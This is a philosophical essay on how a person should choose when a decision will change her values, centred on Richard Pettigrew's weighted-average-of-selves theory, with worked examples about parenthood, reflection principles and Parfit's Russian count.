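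He illustrates the theorem with Effie, who is twenty and deciding whether to join the army. There are two possibilities about what is really valuable. A soldier's life is worth 9 on the first and 1 on the second, while a civilian life is worth 5 on both. Effie now gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. She knows that by thirty she will have a credence of 0.9 in one possibility and 0.1 in the other. She thinks she is equally likely to favour either one, and she knows that enlisting will not affect which one she favours.

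| | Enlisting | Staying a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| Effie at twenty | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5 |
| Effie at thirty, if she admires soldiering | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5 |
| Effie at thirty, if she disapproves of it | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 |

The average of 8.2 and 1.8 is 5, which is what enlisting is worth to Effie now. Her credences obey the Reflection Principle too, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. So she gets the same answer whether she uses her present values or the average of her possible later ones, and either choice is permissible. (Pettigrew's 2018 draft puts staying a civilian at 1.8 and 8.2 in the last two rows, but the utilities it assigns give 5 in both.)

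The older Effie's knowledge still has value. If Effie could put off the decision until she was thirty and lose nothing by waiting, she would enlist if she had come to admire soldiering and otherwise stay a civilian. By her present standards, that plan is worth 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6, which is better than either option is now. But somebody deciding whether to have a child usually can't learn what parents know before she has to choose.

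Effie's case also differs from parenthood in that her opinion will develop the same way whatever she chooses, while the woman's values depend on whether she has the child.

### Changes that a person can see coming

Unlike Effie, Pettigrew's next character, Fernando, knows which way his values will move. His pension scheme offers to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision if he accepts. He would like to accept, but he expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

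For the objectivist, Fernando is now confident that giving to charity is more valuable and knows he will later be confident of the opposite. This violates the Reflection Principle, which would require him to adopt his later view now and turn the offer down. Pettigrew thinks this is the wrong advice. On a natural reading of the case, Fernando won't learn anything about charity or his children before he retires, and his opinion will drift in a way he considers irrational. He should therefore keep his present credences and accept the offer. The case counts against the original principle but not against the weak one, which requires deference only to rational changes.

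Fernando's partner, Franklin, also poses a problem for the Weak Reflection Principle. His scheme lets him give 10% to effective health charities, give 10% to effective educational charities, or give nothing. He now ranks health first, education second and giving nothing last. He has watched his family and acquaintances shift their priorities from health to education as they aged, and he knows he will do the same. He thinks both rankings are reasonable and that he will move from one to the other in a reasonable way. The principle therefore implies that he should put education first now. But it is hard to see why he should, when his present ranking is just as reasonable as the later one.

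Pettigrew supports this verdict with a case about credences rather than values. Suppose a person's evidence justifies any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 in a stock market crash. She starts at 0.45 and gradually moves up to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything. If she knew beforehand that she would do this, the weak principle would require her to start at 0.46. Yet every credence she passes through is reasonable, and her later credence is no better informed than her earlier one.

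These examples assume permissivism, the view that the same evidence can justify more than one credence. Someone who thinks a body of evidence always justifies exactly one credence will say Franklin must be mistaken at one time or the other. That view is more plausible for stock markets than for charities, since it would be surprising if the evidence always settled exactly how much health matters compared with education.

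Franklin should still take some account of what his later self will think. Pettigrew compares the problem with learning that another person disagrees, and borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people with the same evidence each judge whether a hypothesis is true. Each time they do this, nine are right and one is wrong, and each person is the one who is wrong a tenth of the time. You judge that the hypothesis is true, so you are 90% confident. You then ask one of the others at random, who disagrees with you. In a hundred such trials, you would be right in ninety, and in about ten of those you would happen to ask the person who is wrong. You would be wrong in the other ten, and whoever you asked would disagree. So when someone disagrees, you are as likely to be wrong as right, and your confidence should fall to 50%. If the other person agrees with you, it should rise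 to 100%.

The nine other people could be nine of a person's later selves. How far she should move towards a later self's opinion depends on how reliable she thinks that self is about the truth, and she may move part of the way, all of it, or even beyond. Pettigrew argues that an objectivist should then choose by her updated present credences. Her later selves would have no cause for complaint, since they all want to know the truth about value and she has used everything they can tell her. But if their values are not attempts to get at a truth, learning about those values is not enough to do them justice, which leads Pettigrew to his own view that all of a person's selves should count.

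Pettigrew rejects objectivism, although he agrees that there are some facts about value, such as that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratch on his finger. Objectivism requires much more than this. There must be a fact about whether studying particle physics is more valuable than playing in a band, and about how large that difference is compared with other differences in value, because only then is there a single correct utility function for people to have beliefs about. It seems too much to believe that there are facts this detailed about value.

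Objectivism has also faced a formal objection. David Lewis argued that standard decision theory rules out a closely related thesis, that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she expects it to be good. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) replies that one of the conditions Lewis relied on is inconsistent with the version of decision theory he assumed. So Pettigrew's objection that there are not enough facts seems more serious.

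### Desires that change only because of information

Later values could be better informed even if there were no correct utility function. A person may keep the same basic desires and learn something about the world that changes which option serves them best. Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, proposes a rule for desires that is meant to cover this. If D is how desirable something is to a person now and D′ is how desirable it will be to her later, then:

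D(X) = expected D′(X)

Arntzenius calls this rule Desire Reflection. It is meant to express the idea that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. The rule allows foreseeable changes of taste, so a person may like bananas better today and know that she will like oranges better tomorrow. But she may not prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

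One argument for such a rule is that other people can exploit anyone who breaks it. Van Fraassen imagines a boy called Pierino who now values one block as much as three marbles, and who knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. He is willing to sell three marbles today for one block, and in a year he will be willing to buy them back for nine blocks, which would leave him with his original marbles and eight fewer blocks. However, someone who foresees the second trade can refuse the first, as Arntzenius grants about a similar example with coffee and orange juice. Van Fraassen also says that he no longer wants to rest his case on such arguments. At most, these arguments show that Pierino's earlier and later desires fit together badly, and he could fix this by changing either of them.

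Arntzenius has a better argument for a weaker rule, which says only that new information by itself should not lead to violations of Desire Reflection. Suppose a friend started with the same credences and utilities as you, then learned something that he isn't allowed to tell you, although he may advise you on what to do. You should surely take his advice. A later self who differs from you only in knowing more is in the same position as this friend, so you should take her advice too.

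The argument works because the friend shares your utilities. If he also had different tastes, you would want to know whether his advice came from the secret or from his tastes. If becoming a parent only taught the woman in the running example more about the two lives, she should already prefer to have the child. But parenthood would also change her core preferences, so the argument doesn't show that she should defer to the new ones. Rescaling the utilities wouldn't remove the conflict either, because her present and later selves rank the options in opposite orders.

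The rule must be applied with care even when utilities are fixed. Arntzenius applies it to Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, predicted that the player would take only A, and is otherwise empty. Evidential decision theory, which treats an act as evidence about what the predictor has done, values taking A alone at $9 and taking both at $2, so it recommends taking A alone. But if the player could see inside the boxes, she would prefer to take both, since this gives her an extra dollar whatever A contains. The theory therefore recommends a choice that she already knows she would reject with more information, and Arntzenius counts this against it. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by its effects, recommends taking both boxes from the start.

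In *Desire Reflection* (2008), Wolfgang Schwarz replies that people can violate the rule without doing anything wrong, even when no predictor is involved. Suppose a player can pay $1 for a lottery ticket that gives her a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't buy it, she still has a 0.0001 chance of winning because of an administrative error. Buying is worth 0.5 × $999 − 0.5 × $1 = $499, and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she should obviously buy.

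Later she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, and she learns whether she won. Either way, she will hope that she didn't buy one, because $1,000 is better than $999 and losing nothing is better than losing $1. So she can be certain in advance that she will wish she hadn't bought the ticket. If she is confident now that she will buy it, she expects a 50% chance of winning, and so expects that not having bought will later be worth about $500 to her, although it is worth 10 cents now. This violates Desire Reflection, but she is perfectly rational.

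The rule still holds in its conditional form, which says that the desirability of something, given that one will later desire it to degree x, is x. The player will assign a value of $1,000 to not having bought only if she has won. So not buying, given that she will value it at $1,000, means winning without a ticket, which is worth $1,000 to her now. Not buying, given that she will value it at $0, means not winning and not having paid, which is worth $0.

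The version with averages follows from the conditional version for beliefs but not for desires. A person's credence in A is the average of her credences in A given each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is. The desirability of an act is also an average over cases, but each case is weighted by how likely it is *given the act*. The player's chance of winning is 50% only if she buys a ticket. To value not buying, she has to use weights of 0.0001 and 0.9999, and the weighted average of $1,000 and $0 is then 10 cents again.

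Arntzenius has a partial answer to this. When the outcome is a matter of chance, he claims only that causal decision theory satisfies the weaker rule for information that a person could have had before she acted. This restriction excludes the lottery result, but it also excludes what a parent learns from being a parent, which is the case that matters most here.

Another way to deal with the lottery is to judge each option by what the player would later think of it if she had taken it. If she buys a ticket, she can expect the purchase to be worth $499 to her once she knows the result. If she doesn't, she can expect not buying to be worth 10 cents. These are also the values of the two options now. The problem arose because she valued not buying by what she would learn after buying, although her chance of winning depends on whether she buys.

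### When each choice would confirm itself

Facts that don't depend on the choice are different, and here the Reflection Principle limits how much people can learn by choosing. The limit is an inference from the principle, and neither van Fraassen nor Pettigrew is its source. Take the claim that having a child would be better for the woman than staying childless. Suppose that this is a fact about value which she can discover but which her choice can't alter. Then her credence in it should be the same on the supposition that she has the child as on the supposition that she doesn't. If she will respond to each experience only by learning from it, her present credence must equal her expected later credence in both cases. So:

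Expected later credence if she has the child = present credence = expected later credence if she stays childless

Suppose that people who have children always end up 90% confident that having them was better, and that people who don't always end up only 20% confident of this. If the woman knows this and regards both changes as learning, she now has to be both 90% and 20% confident, which is impossible. So at least one of the changes is not purely learning.

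Briggs's correction roughly indicates how much must come from something else. The parent's credence is too high, the non-parent's is too low, or both, and the errors must add up to 0.7. If the woman's own credence is 0.5, and she is right to hold it, the parent's is too high by 0.4 and the non-parent's is too low by 0.3. She can assign more of the error to one of them by changing her present credence, but she can't eliminate it.

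The argument allows parents to learn that parenthood is better, as long as they might have learned the opposite. Suppose the woman's credence is 0.5 now, and she thinks that if she has a child there is an 80% chance that her credence will rise to 0.6 and a 20% chance that it will fall to 0.1. Her expected later credence is still 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. So learning about parenthood could make most parents somewhat more favourable to it, provided that it made a minority much less favourable. It also matters what parents come to believe, since a mother may be very glad to have her son and still think that a childless life would have been just as good for her.

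The woman in the running example foresees that she will prefer whichever life she chooses. If she came to regard the parent she might become as better informed than her childless future self, she should favour having a child now, and if she stayed childless anyway, she should go on thinking that she had missed something. If she expects instead that she would be content without a child and prefer that life, she must think that something other than the facts would explain either this contentment or the parent's enthusiasm.

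An objectivist can reply that what is good for a person may depend on what she becomes. A life with children may really be better for someone who has come to love a child, and a childless life for someone who has built her life around other things. The woman's choice would then change what is good for her, and both of her possible later selves could be right.

This reply is consistent with the Reflection Principle, which applies only to claims whose truth doesn't change over time. A commenter on Schwarz's post gave the example of a runner who faces high hurdles today and low ones tomorrow. Tomorrow she will rightly believe that the hurdles are easy to clear, but that doesn't mean she should believe it today. Schwarz agreed that the principle makes no sense for claims that can change from false to true.

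However, the reply gives up most of what made deference attractive. If parenthood will be good for the woman because she will have become a parent, the parent knows nothing about this that the woman couldn't in principle know now. The woman can already accept that a life with a child would suit the parent and that a childless life would suit the non-parent. She needs to know which of them to become, and neither is better informed about that merely because her own life suits her. She could compare how good each life would be for the person living it, 9 against 6, but this brings back the problem of putting different selves on one scale.

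It is also unclear whether a person may choose a change that she knows isn't learning. Patrick Maher, in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992), denies that rationality requires people to satisfy the Reflection Principle, but argues that under suitable conditions it is irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates it. That seems right for the person who could decide whether to take LSQ, since she wants her beliefs to be true. But a person can want different values without thinking that they are closer to any truth. Giang wants to take jokes more seriously, but he doesn't have to believe that he is mistaken about how much they matter. If he spends more time with Gail for that reason, he is acting on a preference he has now, and her values have no authority over him beyond what that preference gives them.

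### Concepts that the present self lacks

All of these rules compare what a person thinks now with what she expects to think later, so they require her to have some present opinion about the matter. But her later self may have thoughts that she can't have now. Someone who has never studied music can't be 30% confident that the counterpoint in a certain fugue is clumsy, because she doesn't know what counterpoint is. After ten years of study she may care a great deal about it. She has no present credence in the claim, not even a low one or one of 0.5, so the principle has nothing to set equal to her later credence.

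The new concept may also matter only as evidence. The woman already understands the claim that parenthood would be better for her, but she may be unable to put into words some of what would persuade her as a parent, such as what it is like to love that particular child. The proof of the Reflection Principle then fails, because it requires a complete list of the things she might learn and her present credence in the claim given each of them. She can't give a credence conditional on something she can't think of.

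She could add one more item to the list, "something I can't yet describe". That would complete the list, but she still wouldn't know how much to change her view, because something she can't describe might count for parenthood or against it. In the barometer example, she could trust the person who would see it fall because she knew beforehand what a fall would mean for the chance of rain, but she has no such knowledge here.

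She may still trust her later self, as a patient trusts a doctor whose explanation she can't follow. The equation P(A | P′(A) = x) = x doesn't include the evidence, and someone can satisfy it without being able to say what the evidence would be. But the patient has reasons for her trust, such as the doctor's training and record, and the woman would need similar reasons. If parents who say they have learned something can also show better judgement about matters she understands, such as which of their friends would enjoy having children, she would have some reason to trust them on the rest. Without such reasons, she knows only that the parent would have thoughts she can't have now. The same is true of the vampire and, for all she can tell, of some people whose experiences have made their judgement worse.

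## The view that past, present and later values all count

A person might owe her later values some consideration even if they are no better informed than her present ones, because she will hold them and have to live with what she chooses now. Pettigrew builds his theory on this idea. He compares a person to a group whose members disagree. If one member decides for everyone by her own values alone, the others can complain, even if she knows exactly what they want. Pettigrew thinks a person's other selves would have the same complaint against a present self who considered only her own values.

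### Scoring each moment by the preferences of that moment

Pettigrew first considers a simpler rule that also counts every self. Suppose a friend offers on Monday to bring you ice cream on Friday. Early in the week you like lemon sorbet best, but by Friday you always prefer dark chocolate. You should ask for the chocolate. A natural explanation is that all week you value the pleasure of eating, and only the flavour that gives you this pleasure changes. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, relied on the same point when he joked that he didn't want to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it and he hated it.

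One could try to explain every change of values in this way. Pleasure is too narrow to cover careers and children, so Pettigrew suggests that a person always values getting whatever she prefers or endorses at the time. One then scores each moment of a possible life by how well it satisfies the preferences she has at that moment, and combines the scores, perhaps by adding them. This moment-by-moment rule works well for Erik's choice about a theme park trip at ninety. In the running example it seems to favour having the child, as Bykvist's way of judging lives does.

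Pettigrew objects that the rule gives too much importance to satisfaction in the moment. Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While she is writing, she will care a great deal about having written a book, but she won't much like the work and will see no value in half a novel. Other writers have warned her that once she has finished, she will stop caring much about having written one. So she never gets what she wants at the time she wants it, and the rule counts against the whole project. Yet it surely wouldn't be irrational for her to spend years working towards what she valued most during those years.

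In Pettigrew's case, Chinara doesn't value progress for its own sake, so making progress every day doesn't give her something she wants every day. People often have preferences about their lives as a whole or about what happens at other times, and a rule based only on what each moment contains leaves these preferences out. Pettigrew doesn't object to a version in which each self rates the whole life, because that is a special case of his own theory.

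Pettigrew's other objection is that the rule makes it too easy to change one's values. Aneri is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, and the conservation job, which allows some self-direction, would suit her well. Police work allows very little and would frustrate her as she is now. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects that police work would lead her to value conformity much more. It would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones. The moment-by-moment rule therefore requires her to join the police, however much it changes her. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to do anything that replaced one's values with others that were easier to satisfy. He also thinks that a person who cannot escape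 her present values becomes parochial, so he wants a rule that takes both concerns into account.

### A weighted average of selves

Pettigrew distinguishes the values a person has at a particular time, which he calls local, from the values she should use to make a decision. He proposes that the second should be a weighted average of the first. If a person does *a* and the state of the world is *s*, the combined utility is:

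U\*(*a* & *s*) = α₁ × U₁(*a* & *s*) + α₂ × U₂(*a* & *s*) + … + αₙ × Uₙ(*a* & *s*)

Here U₁ to Uₙ are the utility functions she has at successive times in *s*, and α₁ to αₙ are weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. She then calculates expected utilities as usual, with U\* in place of U. Pettigrew has her use only her present credences because he thinks a rational person's present credences already take proper account of her past and later ones. Her present utilities don't take account of her past and later utilities in this way, unless objectivism about value is true.

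Only the selves who exist in a given course of events help to rate it. If Aneri joins the police, these are her past self, her present self and her later self as a police officer. The later self who would have worked in conservation does not help to rate Aneri's life in the police. The weight given to each self may also differ from one course of events to another.

To illustrate the rule, Pettigrew supposes that Aneri's past and present selves rate police work at 3 and conservation work at 5, and that as a police officer she would rate police work at 10. He gives her past selves no weight, her present self a weight of α, and her future self the remaining 1 − α. Police work then scores 3α + 10(1 − α) and conservation work scores 5, so she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

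A rating of 10 is a much larger gain than the "very slightly better" fit in the original story. If the police officer rated her work at only 5.1, joining the police would have the higher average only if α were below about 0.05. So the average meets the objection to the moment-by-moment rule, since a tiny gain in fit can't justify a large departure from Aneri's present values unless those values are given almost no weight.

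There are other ways to combine ratings, such as taking the median. Pettigrew argues for averages because he thinks a compromise shouldn't be further from the members' views than necessary. In his example, Omar, Pepijn and Quentin rate the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and darts at 6, 9 and 3. A compromise of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be odd, because 6 and 4 is closer to all three of them. Pettigrew argues that any compromise other than a weighted average has this defect, and that no weighted average does. He measures the distance between sets of ratings as one would measure it between points on a map, and defends this choice separately.

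Averages can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew takes this problem from the philosopher Hild and illustrates it with Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. It may be a biopic of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura rates the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% confident that it is the biopic. Noni rates them the other way round and is 75% confident that it is the drama. Each therefore values going at 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1, and staying at home at 0, so they should go. But if they average their ratings for each film separately, each film averages −1, and they should stay at home.

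A person's selves at different times may agree about a loosely described outcome for conflicting reasons. To avoid this, Pettigrew proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible later self cares about. This is hard for someone deciding whether to have a child, since she may not think of some of the things that parents care about.

### Applying the average to the running example

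Let *w* be the weight of the woman's present self and 1 − *w* the weight of her later self. (If her past selves shared her present values, *w* can cover them too.) The present self rates having the child at 4, and the parent would rate it at 9. If the woman stays childless, both selves rate that life at 6. So:

- Having the child: 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*
- Staying childless: 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6

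She should have the child if *w* is below 0.6 and stay childless if it is above. The parent's rating of childlessness, 3, doesn't count, because the parent doesn't exist in the childless life.

Halving the parent's scale turns her 9 and 3 into 4.5 and 1.5, which describe her own preferences equally well. But the total for having the child becomes 4*w* + 4.5(1 − *w*), which can't be more than 4.5, so having the child is never the better option, whatever the weights.

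| Weight of the present self | Having the child, if the parent's rating is 9 | Having the child, if the parent's rating is 4.5 | Staying childless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 4.35 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.05 | 6 |

The two selves therefore need a common zero as well as a common unit. If we subtract 5 from both of the parent's original ratings, they become 4 and −2. The parent still prefers having the child by 6 points, but the score for having the child is now 4 whatever *w* is. In a group with fixed members and fixed values, such a shift would change every option's score by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged. But the woman's choice determines which later self will exist, so the shift lowers the score of only one option.

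### Putting two selves on one scale

A standard way to measure a single self's utilities starts by assigning any two numbers, say 0 and 10, to her worst and best outcomes. If she is indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 4. Since the 0 and 10 are arbitrary, we can't tell from this method how one self's 4 compares with another's.

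Stipulating that every self's worst outcome gets 0 and her best gets 1 can raise the number for an outcome she values no more than before. Pettigrew's example is Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new torture becomes his worst outcome, which raises the numbers for the outcomes above it, including lemon ice cream, although he doesn't like ice cream any more than he did.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested that a person can compare how much outcomes matter to different people by imagining herself in their place and asking whether she would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. To use this method, the woman would have to imagine being the parent she might become. Paul thinks she can't, and Pettigrew isn't sure he could do it in his own case.

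Another idea is to look for things whose value hasn't changed. As a police officer, Aneri might say that she values chocolate ice cream exactly as much as she used to, and vanilla too. Pettigrew argues that this can't be literally true, because how much she values an outcome in which she eats chocolate ice cream depends on the rest of that outcome, including her job, and she now feels differently about her job. She can mean only that having chocolate instead of vanilla adds as much to a life as it did before, which would fix the unit of the scale but not its zero point.

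Pettigrew's own proposal, the matching intervals solution, is to match a change over time with a difference at one time. Suppose the woman now gives ratings of 8 and 3 to two lives that differ only in her job, and ratings of 7 and 4 to two that differ only in how near her friends live. After having the child, she judges that parenthood has risen in her estimation by as much as the old gap between the two jobs, so her new rating for it is 4 + 5 = 9. If she also judges that childlessness has fallen by as much as the old gap between having her friends near and far away, her new rating for that is 6 − 3 = 3. Two judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make them, because they only have to compare differences, not say how strong a desire is in absolute terms.

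However, judging how far something has risen in one's estimation already requires comparing one's earlier and later selves. The proposal explains how to turn such comparisons into numbers, but it doesn't show that people make them accurately. The parent is also better placed to make them than the woman, who has to choose before she has experienced both outlooks. She could ask parents how much their estimations changed and assume that hers would change about as much.

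According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objected in 2022 that Pettigrew's theory assumes that comparisons between selves are meaningful. The entry adds that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult. Pettigrew mentions that some people report lower well-being right after a calamity but soon return to about their old level. One explanation is that they use the scale differently now that they have seen how bad life can be. Parents who rate their lives at 9 out of 10 may also be using the scale differently from people without children.

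Even so, the woman may not need exact numbers. If she sets *w* at 0.4, having the child scores higher as long as the parent's rating is above about 7.3, so she only needs to be confident that it exceeds that figure. People already make rough comparisons like this, as when someone says she cares much less about money than she did at twenty. If all such remarks were meaningless, it would be hard to see how anyone could take later preferences into account at all.

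The philosopher Voorhoeve thinks that every measure of welfare based on satisfying preferences will have serious drawbacks when preferences change. Judging the change by a person's later preferences neglects her present interest in shaping what she will want. Judging it by her present preferences ignores how she would see her interests afterwards, and measures her later welfare by values that may be alien to her. He suggests using a list of goods that people with different conceptions of welfare all recognise. For the woman, the list might include health and close relationships. This would avoid comparing the strengths of her desires at different times, but a good life with a child and a good life without one might score about equally on it.

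### How much each self should count

Pettigrew thinks rationality hardly restricts the weights. As Burri (2022) notes in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, they only have to add up to one. Two women with the same values could therefore make opposite choices, one setting *w* at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, and both be rational.

He does think some weights are more reasonable than others. According to Burri, he draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea of psychological connectedness, which depends on such things as how many memories two selves share and how similar their values are. It is reasonable to give more weight to selves more closely connected to the present one. This guards against alienation and prevents a person from dropping her values as soon as she could satisfy others better.

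In a 2021 post on Cardiff University's *Open for Debate* blog, Pettigrew explains the weights in terms of obligation. The present self has the power to decide on behalf of the collective, which she received from her predecessor and will pass on to her successor. Because her decisions affect later selves, she has something like a moral duty to consider their values, though she may be allowed to give her own a bit more weight. She may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is. Pettigrew admits that these duties allow a wide range of weights, and he says that it can be rational for him to adopt a child even if he doesn't currently want to.

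Weighting selves by their connection to the present one is awkward for transformative choices, because the more an experience would change a person, the less her later self counts and the higher that self's rating has to be to make up for it. If the woman sets *w* at 0.6, the parent's rating has to be above 9 for having a child to score higher. The rating has to be above 14 at 0.8 and above 24 at 0.9. A person can still choose a deep change, but only if she expects to value the result very highly.

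The number of selves also matters, because the formula has a term for each time and a parent may live as a parent for decades. If the woman counted one self for this year and one for each of the next 49, and weighted them equally, her present self would have a weight of only 0.02. Having the child would then come to 8.9, and her present reluctance would hardly matter. To avoid this, she has to give her present self more than an equal weight, which Pettigrew justifies by appeal to connectedness.

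Burri doubts that connectedness always leads to the right choice. In the published version of the book, Fernando will later want his pension money for portraits of himself and his pets, not for his children. Connectedness supports Pettigrew's verdict that he should commit the money to charity now, because he is closer to his present self than to his retired one. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give the money to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to the portraits now. Burri thinks it is at least as reasonable for Fernanda to give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

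Pettigrew can accept this, since he doesn't claim to have listed everything that bears on the weights. But if Fernanda has to judge which of her selves has the better values to set the weights, she will have done most of the deciding before she takes an average. Burri concludes that the formula is more useful for checking decisions people have reached in other ways than for guiding decisions, although she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

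Reviewing Pettigrew's book, Strohmaier (2021) suggests that preferences about one's own preferences deserve more attention than the book gives them. For example, a woman who doesn't want a child may wish that she did. Pettigrew gives two reasons not to let such wishes decide in general. They often change along with the preferences they concern, so a person may now be glad not to want children and later be glad that she does. And if the woman's wish conflicts with her preference, she could resolve the conflict by giving up either one. These are good reasons to think that such wishes can't settle every case, but they don't show that she should ignore hers when she sets *w*. Wanting to become more like the parent seems a good reason to give the parent more weight.

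### Whether a later self is someone else

Paul's other objection is that Pettigrew treats a person's later self as a third party. When the woman thinks about life as a parent, she wants to know about a life that she herself will lead but can't yet see from the inside. She is not working out how to be fair to somebody else who will raise her child. For Paul, the separation between the two selves makes transformative choices a problem, so a theory that starts from this separation seems to leave the problem unsolved.

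Pettigrew accepts the separation and denies that people are as unified as the objection assumes. In the blog post he places his view in a tradition that includes David Hume and, on one contested reading, the Buddhist doctrine that there is no unchanging self. He also cites the feminist philosophers Jean Grimshaw and Seyla Benhabib, who argued that many liberal ideas of autonomy rely on a unified self that people typically don't have. The formula doesn't require this view, since one can average a person's values at different times without deciding whether she is one self or many. But the claim that selves have duties to each other seems to depend on the comparison with other people.

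That comparison is weakest where the choice determines who belongs to the group. A committee chairman who can appoint new members can get a majority for almost anything. Similarly, an option scores well under Pettigrew's rule if it creates a later self who is very enthusiastic about it, even if the enthusiasm is only an effect of the change, as it may be with the vampire. Giving the present self more weight makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, because as long as the later self has some weight, a high enough rating from it will outweigh the present self's reluctance.

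Briggs, who first raised the problem of comparing utilities between selves, offered an alternative in 2015. The Stanford entry describes it as favouring the preferences a person actually has over those she would have had if she had chosen differently, without favouring her present preferences over her later ones. So if the woman stays childless, the parent's enthusiasm remains hypothetical and gives her no reason to think she chose badly. If she has the child, the parent's preferences matter as much as her present ones.

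This fits ordinary prudence in cases like Erik's, but the woman's actual preferences depend on what she chooses. Suppose we give her two selves equal weight and judge both options by the preferences she will actually have. If she has the child, those preferences favour having the child, by 6.5 to 4.5 on average. If she doesn't, they favour staying childless, by 6 to 4. Either choice would turn out to be right, so she needs another way to decide. She could compare how well each life scores by the preferences she would have in it, 6.5 against 6, but this again requires a common scale. Pettigrew's formula makes this comparison when *w* is 0.5, and it likewise doesn't count the parent's preferences about the childless life. The main remaining difference seems to be that he allows the present self to count for more.

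### How much deference this involves

In the running example, the weight *w* measures how far the woman defers to her later values. If it is 1, she ignores the parent, and if it is 0, she goes entirely by the parent's rating of parenthood. In between, the parent's values can outweigh her present preference for staying childless. At 0.5, for example, she should have the child, by 6.5 to 6. This deference goes further than taking advice, because the parent's values count even if the parent knows nothing that the woman doesn't, and even if the woman doesn't now care what the parent will want.

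But the present self sets the weights, and the parent might well have set them differently. If the woman gives her present values a weight of 0.7 and stays childless, the parent she might have become would presumably have wanted a lower number. So the two selves can disagree about the weights just as they disagree about parenthood, and averaging their opinions about the weights would require further weights. Pettigrew lets the present self decide because she has the power to. Someone has to decide, and no other self is available, but having that power doesn't make her choice of weights correct.

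The duty to later selves is supposed to limit how she may use this power. Since Pettigrew thinks rationality alone would let her set *w* at 1, any requirement to defer has to come from this duty. A woman who feels no such duty could ask why she should defer now to the wishes of a later self who will exist only if she chooses to have a child.

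## The view that present values keep their authority

In Pettigrew's retelling of an example from Derek Parfit, Pyotr is a young Russian count in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates when his father dies. He is a socialist and wants the land to go to the peasants who farm it. But he has seen many young socialists lose their ideals as they grow older, and he fears that he will too. So he signs a legal document that will transfer the land to the peasants on his father's death. Only his wife, Anna, can void it, and she promises to refuse if he ever asks her to. Years later, when his father dies, Pyotr has become as bourgeois as he feared, and he asks Anna to void the document.

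Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. Someone who has received a promise can usually release the other person from it, but Parfit argues that the older Pyotr can't release Anna because he is, in an ethically important sense, a different person from the young man who received her promise.

This explanation helps the young Pyotr's case less than it seems to. If the older man is someone else, the young man is giving away another person's inheritance, and it isn't obvious what entitles him to do that. Agreeing that Pyotr had become a different person would not settle whose values should decide what happens to the land.

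A better defence is that the young Pyotr wants the peasants to have the land whether or not he goes on wanting it. Owning the land will be as good for them after he stops caring as it would be now. If he deferred to his later values, he would be treating his socialism as a wish for his own satisfaction, which it never was. On the fourth view, a person should choose by the values she holds now, even if she expects to lose them. The woman in the running example should then stay childless, by 6 to 4, unless she already cares about how she would see things as a parent.

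### Ideals and tastes

It would be silly to treat ice cream the way Pyotr treats his land. A defender of present values can agree with Pettigrew that someone ordering on Monday for Friday should choose chocolate if she will prefer it by then, because she already wants to enjoy Friday's ice cream. His brother's joke about broccoli is funny because it treats a dislike as a principle one mustn't betray.

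So it matters whether a person wants something only on condition that she will still like it when she gets it. Tastes usually carry this condition, unlike ideals, but many preferences are a mixture of the two. For example, Pettigrew would dislike having less time for his friends if he became a parent. He has noticed that some people who become parents like their friends as much as ever but now value time with their child more. If he wants to see his friends only because he enjoys it, he can expect to mind the loss less once he has a child, and he should give it less weight now. But if he thinks he owes his friends his time, later ceasing to mind doesn't make up for the loss.

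Parfit objected that subjectivism, which traces a person's reasons to her desires, can't explain why her future reasons should have any authority now. Shemmer partly agrees in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepting that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation.

The strictest version of the present-values view is Humeanism, which holds that a person has a reason to do something only if it fulfils, or is a means to fulfilling, a desire she has now. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's counterexample is a short-lived desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, which he thinks it is clearly irrational to act on. Humeans can't disregard every present desire about the future, because they need such desires to explain why people are prudent. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that Humeanism, correctly understood, can explain both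 prudence and other conduct motivated by present desires about the future.

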